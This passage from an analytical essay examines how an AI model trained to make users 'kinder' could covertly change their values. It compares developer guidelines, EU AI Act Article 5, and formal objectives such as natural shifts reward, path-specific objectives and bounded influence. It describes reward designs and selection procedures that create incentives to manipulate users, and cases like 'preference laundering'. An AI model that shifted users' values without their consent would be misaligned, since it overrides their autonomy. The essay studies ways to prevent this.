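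Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a system that the Commission considers unlikely to meet the condition of significant harm, even though it uses subliminal techniques, the least open kind the article covers. The system encourages healthy choices, such as giving up smoking. The company behind the kindness assistant would certainly cite this example.

The comparison is limited because giving up smoking is good for almost everyone, and many smokers, like Sunstein's Ted, already want to do it. People disagree about what kindness requires, and a mistaken idea of it can do serious damage. A court could also reject the Commission's view. But under the article's own wording, the ban does not cover covert influence that is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if the person never agreed to it.

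People who think any secret attempt to change Dana's character wrongs Dana will see this as a serious gap. A defender of the law can reply that the harm condition keeps the ban from covering a lot of ordinary persuasion. According to Arthur Cox, the guidelines also don't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative, as long as it complies with the Act and other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights.

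The number of users may weaken the company's defence. Suppose guilt does significant harm to only one user in 100,000. Among 100 million users, that is

100,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,000 people.

The article covers harm to individuals as well as groups, so showing that the average user is unharmed may not help the company. A regulator would still have to link the harm to decisions that the assistant had impaired.

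Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. The simulated users whom Williams and colleagues described as gullible wouldn't qualify for being gullible alone.

### A proposal to protect preferences

While the EU was negotiating the Act, Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed a broader ban in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). They urged lawmakers to extend "behaviour" to include preferences, because preferences and behaviour affect each other. They also proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands how the AI is influencing them. The adopted text of Article 5(1)(a) refers only to behaviour.

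Their changes would affect the case of the user who slowly came to care more about family. The law could apply to the change in what the user wanted, even before the user lent any money. The decision to lend, though calm, would no longer count as informed, because the user didn't know about the assistant's influence.

The proposal would probably still not protect Dana, because it keeps the harm condition. It would do so only if lawmakers or courts treated an unwanted change of values as a significant harm in itself. They would also need a way to tell distorted preferences from ones that have merely changed, since a good novel or a year abroad can change what someone wants.

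### Good purposes, disclosure and slow change

The four sets of rules differ on three points that matter for the kindness assistant:

| | Does a good purpose help the company? | Must it disclose the influence? | Do the rules cover slow change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, for Claude | Not if the method is manipulative | Claude should be comfortable disclosing it, which falls short of a duty to do so | Partly, through the concern for long-term flourishing |
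| OpenAI, for its models | Not if the method is manipulative | OpenAI promises transparency in its own products and encourages it in others | Not specifically, though the limit on "scaled" manipulation might apply |
| Google DeepMind, for its models | Yes, because the manipulation level concerns harmful misuse | No | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not directly, but a beneficial effect makes significant harm less likely | No, though disclosure could make a technique less deceptive | Harm can build up over time, but an impaired decision has to cause it |

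Slow change is the hardest of the three to regulate. Suppose the assistant has 300 conversations with Dana in a year and makes one accurate, relevant remark in each about how a colleague might feel. A reviewer who checked any one conversation against Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules would probably approve it. A reviewer could detect the pattern only by comparing many conversations, or by comparing Dana with similar people who hadn't used the assistant.

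Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October update explains how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. That should make the assistant more helpful, but if its own remarks have gradually changed what Dana wants, it will treat the new preference as Dana's and could follow it faithfully.

The developers' rules also apply only to their own models. A company could build its kindness assistant on a small open-source model and select the most persuasive replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, without agreeing to Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's rules. If it offered the assistant in the EU, Article 5 would still apply, but the ban would still require significant harm.

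## How to write an improvement goal that respects consent

The developers' rules and the EU's ban leave a company much freedom in writing its own objective. Researchers have proposed several objectives that avoid rewarding a system for changing people, or that limit how far it may change them. Most of their examples concern systems that serve people's preferences, so a company that wants its users to become kinder would have to adapt the proposals somewhat.

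### Judging the assistant by values it didn't change

Carroll and colleagues describe an objective called "natural shifts reward", which scores a system by the values people would have had without it. Those values can still change over time, since people also change by themselves. The score at step t is

Σ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the sum covers every cognitive state θ that the person could be in, and R_θ is the reward that the person would give in that state.

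Suppose that without the assistant, Dana has a 70% chance of still being blunt in a year and a 30% chance of having mellowed. The assistant could soften one of Dana's reviews unasked. Blunt Dana would rate that at −4 and mellow Dana at 6, so it scores

0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1.

Leaving the review alone scores 0, so the assistant leaves it alone. It also gains nothing by persuading Dana to mellow, because the 70% and the 30% are based on what would happen without the assistant.

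This objective can still lead to harmful influence. Derek, the reluctant poet, would have kept his ambition if his assistant had done nothing. The assistant therefore scores well by making him a poet, and his later misery doesn't lower its score. The objective also doesn't reward helping people progress further than they would have alone. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot scores best by encouraging them.

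A stricter proposal in the same paper, "constrained real-time reward", lets people judge each step by their current values, but allows only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

This constraint forbids the system from influencing the person at all. It protects Bob, because showing him conspiracy theories would change him. But θ includes beliefs and moods as well as values. If a user asks what a charity does with its money, a true answer may change how the user judges the assistant's next suggestion, and the constraint then forbids the answer. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

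The constraint is even less useful for a kindness score. A policy that doesn't influence the person can't raise g(θ), so no permitted behaviour could advance the company's kindness goal.

### When every possible self must agree

Unambiguous desirability, the rule that every version of a person must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction, does allow some influence. Whether it allows anything in practice depends on how many versions there are. Suppose the assistant could turn blunt Dana into a gentle Dana or into a proud Dana who resents all help, and that the three would rate its options like this:

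| | Do nothing | Offer a gentler wording | Induce guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt Dana | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Gentle Dana | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Proud Dana | 0 | −1 | −6 |

If only the first two versions of Dana were possible, the assistant could offer a gentler wording, since both prefer that to nothing. It couldn't use guilt, because blunt Dana objects to that. If proud Dana is also possible, the assistant can't make the offer either, so it has to do nothing. Making the offer only rarely wouldn't help, because proud Dana would still rate a 1% chance of it as worse than no chance.

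This can happen even if Proud Dana never exists. The rule covers every cognitive state that *some* policy could produce, including policies the developer would never use. A system that can change people in more ways therefore has to satisfy more possible versions of them. That may be a sensible precaution with a very persuasive system, but it also means the rule can forbid a useful service because one possible version of a person would resent it.

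Carroll and colleagues add a second condition. The system must choose a permitted policy that no other permitted policy could improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This stops the system from choosing inaction when an option that is better for every version is available, but it may still do nothing when there is no such option. Kanwal and Tran expect the combined rule to recommend inaction in many real situations. They conclude that developers must decide which changes are acceptable instead of relying on a requirement of agreement.

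### Removing the reward that passes through changed values

A developer can also let a system affect people's values but make sure that it earns no reward by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into a robust part, which the system may use to earn reward, and a "delicate" part, which it should not use as a means to an end. Something is delicate if developers can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. People's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples.

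Their method works in four steps:

1. The developer decides what counts as delicate, such as a user's values.
2. The developer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop if the system took it.
3. For each possible action, the developer calculates the reward that would follow if the action had all its usual effects except those on the delicate part, which develops as it would under the default.
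4. The system trains on that calculated reward.

If Z stands for the user's values and ā for the default action, the score for action a is

U(a, Z under ā).

The paper illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The robot earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary reward-maximizing robot pushes that person into the river to get past. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

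If the robot sometimes acts at random, however, it may push the person off the path by accident. It then deliberately takes the short way because the path is clear. An assistant trained this way wouldn't try to soften Dana, but if Dana softened as a side effect of its advice, it would adapt to the change. People would often want this, but it means accidental changes can become permanent.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where a recommender showed articles to users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that a system with no reason to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The study of AI "thinking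 partners" gives some reason to doubt that values are stable in this sense, since conversations shifted people's priorities although nobody had given the models that aim.

Experiments can't measure the required quantity over more than one step, because nobody can observe a Dana who received a year of advice but kept the values Dana would have had without it, so developers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. The paper acknowledges that deciding what is delicate is also an ethical choice.

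If the score depends only on g(θ), replacing Dana's values with the values Dana would have had anyway makes the score the same whatever the assistant does. The company therefore has to reward something else, such as how well the assistant answered Dana's request.

### A limit on how far people may move

Kanwal and Tran, who would steer influence rather than forbid it, propose a limit on its size. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The divergence at step t is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

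Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

The rule then sets two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B is a budget for total divergence, and the paper presents δ as a limit on speed.

Suppose a questionnaire measures kindness from 0 to 100, the budget B is 20 and the limit δ is 3. The assistant has ten conversations with Dana, and the company measures the divergence after each. If the first conversation moves Dana 2 points and the change lasts, it counts ten times and uses the whole budget. If the assistant waits until the last conversation and moves Dana 3 points, it uses only 3 points of the budget. The budget restricts early influence much more than late influence. If the company starts a new budget every ten conversations and uses Dana's changed score as the new baseline, the assistant can move Dana another 3 points each time.

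The second limit doesn't control speed either, because it only restricts how far Dana may be from the baseline at any moment. The assistant could move Dana the full 3 points in one evening. A speed limit would have to restrict how much that distance changes from one step to the next, for example by requiring that Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1) stay below half a point.

Averages can also hide large changes. If a method has an even chance of making Dana 10 points kinder or 10 points crueller, the expected change is zero and the rule permits it. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the full range of possible outcomes, which would reveal the possible harm.

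A company can repair these faults, but the rule still doesn't distinguish between influence through guilt and influence through honest discussion, and a system trained on a kindness score would influence every user as much as the rule allowed. So bounded influence works better as a safeguard on a service that people have chosen than as permission to influence people who haven't chosen it. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, such as "epistemic integrity", which requires that a person's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences don't increase on average.

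### Who chooses the baseline

All these proposals compare the person with someone who doesn't exist. The choice of comparison can decide whether a system passes.

Suppose Dana's kindness score is 50 today. Without the assistant, a bad boss would bring it down to 46 within a year, while a good human coach would bring it up to 60. With the assistant, it reaches 54. That is 8 points from her score with the bad boss, 6 points from her score with the coach and 4 points from her score today. If the assistant may move her score at most 5 points from the baseline, it passes only when the baseline is today's score, so a company that can choose its own baseline will be tempted to choose that one.

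Some existing standards for natural preference change are mostly matters of convenience. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises an earlier method that counted a shift as natural if it would have happened to a user who saw random recommendations. Nobody's tastes normally develop that way, so it is hard to see why that should be the standard.

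Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education, where the purpose is to change the pupil. They also admit that a baseline of how a person would have developed without intervention works badly when that path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because keeping the person close to it is not a success.

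If people request the service, the company could estimate how they would have changed without the assistant by randomly asking some applicants to wait three months and comparing them with those who start at once. An outside auditor should choose the measures and publish the comparison. This would show what the assistant changed, but not whether the change was good.

### Wishes about how to change

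Ashton and Franklin argue that none of these causal methods can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because whether a change is welcome depends on what the person wants to become. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually introduced mushroom dishes would help that person, but a rule against changing preferences would prevent it.

People also have wishes about the method of change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". Carroll and colleagues' model can express these wishes only indirectly, and they suggest letting people explicitly evaluate the move from one set of values to another. A developer could ask Dana to approve a combination of change and method, such as "more patient, through practice", and rule out everything else.

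Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender which can predict how an item will change a user should ask permission before showing it. They compare this with film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. They also suggest that a system tell users which preferences it has inferred, so that a user wrongly classified as a lover of 1970s musicals can correct it. An assistant could similarly tell Dana, "You seem to want gentler reviews", and Dana could reply that last week's gentle review was for a colleague who had just lost a parent.

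Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a user may have a faint wish to be more generous and a strong wish to save for a house. They also point out that not everyone thinks calm reflection reveals what they truly want, since some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. An assistant therefore has to ask what a wish means to the user and how much it matters to them.

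### "Make users kinder", rewritten

The formal proposals all either permit some harmful influence or forbid a good deal of helpful influence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of what to do when someone's values change. A good teacher or coach asks what the person wants, explains the method and lets them leave. The company could write similar conditions into its goal:

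> When a user asks for help becoming kinder, help with what that user means by "kinder". Explain the aim and the methods before starting. Use accurate reasons and exercises that the user can inspect and refuse. Stop when the user says so.

The company would also need to forbid its engineers from rewarding the assistant for changes in users' values. Each of the six conditions blocks a particular step toward manipulation, and the company can test each condition.

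| Condition | What it blocks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks | The developer adopts improvement as an outcome for everyone | Run conversations with simulated users who never ask, and count how often the assistant brings up their character |
| The aim is the user's own | The developer's idea of kindness becomes the standard | Give the assistant users with conflicting ideas of kindness, and check that its help follows each user's idea |
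| The means are accurate reasons, open to inspection | The assistant uses whatever persuades | Include simulated users who respond only to guilt. The assistant should fail to change them |
| Training does not reward changed values | The score favours any method that changes people | Alter the records of what users valued afterwards and recalculate the rewards. None should change |
| The company discloses the aim and method | Values shift without the user noticing | Ask users what the assistant is trying to change and how, then compare their answers with its instructions |
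| The user can stop | Approval from changed users keeps the programme going | End the programme every three months unless the user renews it, and check that the assistant doesn't argue against leaving |

The first test needs a large sample, because even a rare failure can affect many people. If the assistant brings up an unwilling user's character in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 3,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of catching it. The same failure rate would produce 100,000 intrusions in 100 million conversations.

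*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the second test. It gave 25 language models 500 simulated requests from users with odd values, such as a passion for palindromes, who each had to choose between that value and an ordinary benefit, such as money. Another model marked the replies down if they steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best across all six behaviours the benchmark measured.

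A low score doesn't necessarily mean manipulation. If a user is about to turn down a better salary because the company's name isn't a palindrome, a friend would probably say something. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values so that moral disagreements and safety filters wouldn't distort the results, but this makes it harder to predict how the models would treat Dana's bluntness. The test also covers only single replies, so it would miss manipulation that builds gradually over many replies. The researchers discourage developers from training models to raise the scores, which is sensible, because a model could learn to defer to users only on strange values like those in the test.

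The third test should deliberately include rare types of user. If only 2% of users are exploitable, as in one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. The company should also ask users about relevant facts before and after the programme. If they come to believe that a charity saves more lives than it does, the assistant has failed even if they have become more generous.

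The ban on rewarding changed values is the easiest condition to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues use a result about causal diagrams that can help. In a model with a single decision, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. A company can draw the diagram and look for chains that pass through users' values. Rewarding an assistant for users' scores on a kindness questionnaire obviously creates such a chain. Rewarding it for a thumbs-up from Dana after six months does too, because the assistant may have changed how Dana judges it. It would be safer to have independent reviewers compare each reply with Dana's original written request.

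The standard used to decide which systems to keep is also a reward. In the recommender simulation, a procedure regularly replaced the least successful systems with copies of the most successful, so the researchers had to apply their method to the selection score too. If a company scores individual replies honestly but always keeps the version with the most renewals, it brings back the incentive to manipulate users.

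The right to stop is limited, because leaving the programme ends the assistant's future influence but doesn't restore Dana's earlier values. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more it should have to meet requirements such as disclosure, reversibility and a way for people to contest what it does. Since nobody can promise to reverse a change of values, the company should keep the steps small and ask for consent again often.

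### Four hard cases

The man who wants to humiliate his wife will never ask to become kinder, so under the rewritten goal the assistant doesn't set out to change him. It still refuses to write the messages, and its reasons for refusing may change his mind, which the goal allows. But when he asks about his taxes the next day, the assistant helps with them and doesn't bring up his marriage again. This restraint may cause suffering for his wife, who didn't consent to it either.

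Even an enthusiastic ten-year-old can't fully understand what a year-long programme might do to their character. A parent could give permission, using what a good human tutor would do as the standard, but the child should still be able to stop. The parent's permission also needs limits. If a father asks the assistant to make his daughter more forgiving because he keeps breaking promises to her, the goal serves him more than her. The assistant could help her say how the broken promises make her feel, but it shouldn't train her to mind them less. As she grows up, the company should ask for her consent instead of relying on his.

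Consent is also doubtful when the assistant has encouraged it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of users' preferences through long interaction. Ashton and Franklin see a similar loophole in their proposal to ask permission, because a recommender could first change users' meta-preferences and then get their agreement.

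The company can look for this in its enrolment figures. Suppose 5% of new users sign up for the kindness programme, compared with 15% of people who have used the ordinary assistant for a year. The difference may have an innocent cause, since people who stay for a year probably trust the assistant more. To find out, the company could randomly give some new users a version that never comments on anyone's character, then compare their enrolment with that of other new users a year later. It should also treat the wish to enrol as delicate, so that the ordinary assistant is not rewarded when somebody signs up.

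The last case involves no invalid consent at all. Suppose 10 million people freely join, and most of them accept the assistant's suggested meaning of "kinder". Imagine a scale from 0, for people who give only to family and friends, to 100, for people who give only to strangers. Users average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the assistant moves everyone a fifth of the way towards 50, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to

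15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12.

People have become more alike, even though no individual has moved very far and the average hasn't moved at all. Each of them consented to a change in themselves, but nobody consented to living in a more uniform society, which also affects people who never joined.

If a society's members freely choose the same thing, that is easier to defend when they chose from several options than when they just accepted the first one. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to have many centres of oversight. For the kindness assistant, this could mean asking users to describe kindness before it suggests anything, and letting religious groups, charities and others offer their own programmes. The company should also publish how far its users' values have diverged or converged, because tests of individual conversations can't detect this.

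### The good that this gives up

Respecting consent could mean preventing much less harm. Suppose 100 million users each send ten hurtful messages a year. An assistant that tried to improve everyone's character might prevent one in ten, or 100 million messages. If only 5% of users joined a voluntary programme, and it prevented two in ten of their messages, it would prevent 10 million, which is 90 million fewer. The loss could be greater if the people who send the worst messages didn't join.

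Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems would miss too many chances to do good if they only waited for requests. It praises the lorry driver who stops to help at a crash without being told to, and the financial adviser who mentions that a client could leave money to charity. It says AI systems should take similar initiative, even when this is slightly worse for the user, because the benefits could be enormous as these systems gain more responsibility. It also suggests that if users could decide how AI behaves in everyone's conversations, they might want it to steer people gently towards actions that benefit everyone.

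This is a good argument for some openly announced rules. Dana might dislike reminders about harsh emails and still be glad that the boss gets them. But the argument relies on a guess about what users would choose. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes positions and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% wouldn't necessarily welcome it. Even if a large majority were in favour, those who object wouldn't have consented, though people do accept some public rules on the basis of majority support.

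Forethought also proposes limits that bring the two sides closer together. The AI's prosocial tendencies should be uncontroversial and public, and should take the form of virtues and simple rules rather than goals it pursues. They should rank below prohibitions on deceiving people and on influencing their decisions without openly disclosing and explaining the AI's opinion. The philosopher Will MacAskill takes a similar middle position in an interview with Robert Wiblin, favouring AI that helps users reflect on their values over AI that promotes a particular moral view.

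An assistant within these limits could tell Dana that an email seems harsher than necessary, explain why, and then help send whichever version Dana prefers. This would meet every condition of the rewritten goal except the first, since Dana didn't ask for the comment. One comment seems no worse than a remark from a colleague, but three hundred a year would amount to an improvement programme, even if each was honest, and Dana should be able to turn them off. Some of the people who turned them off would be those whose colleagues most needed them to listen.
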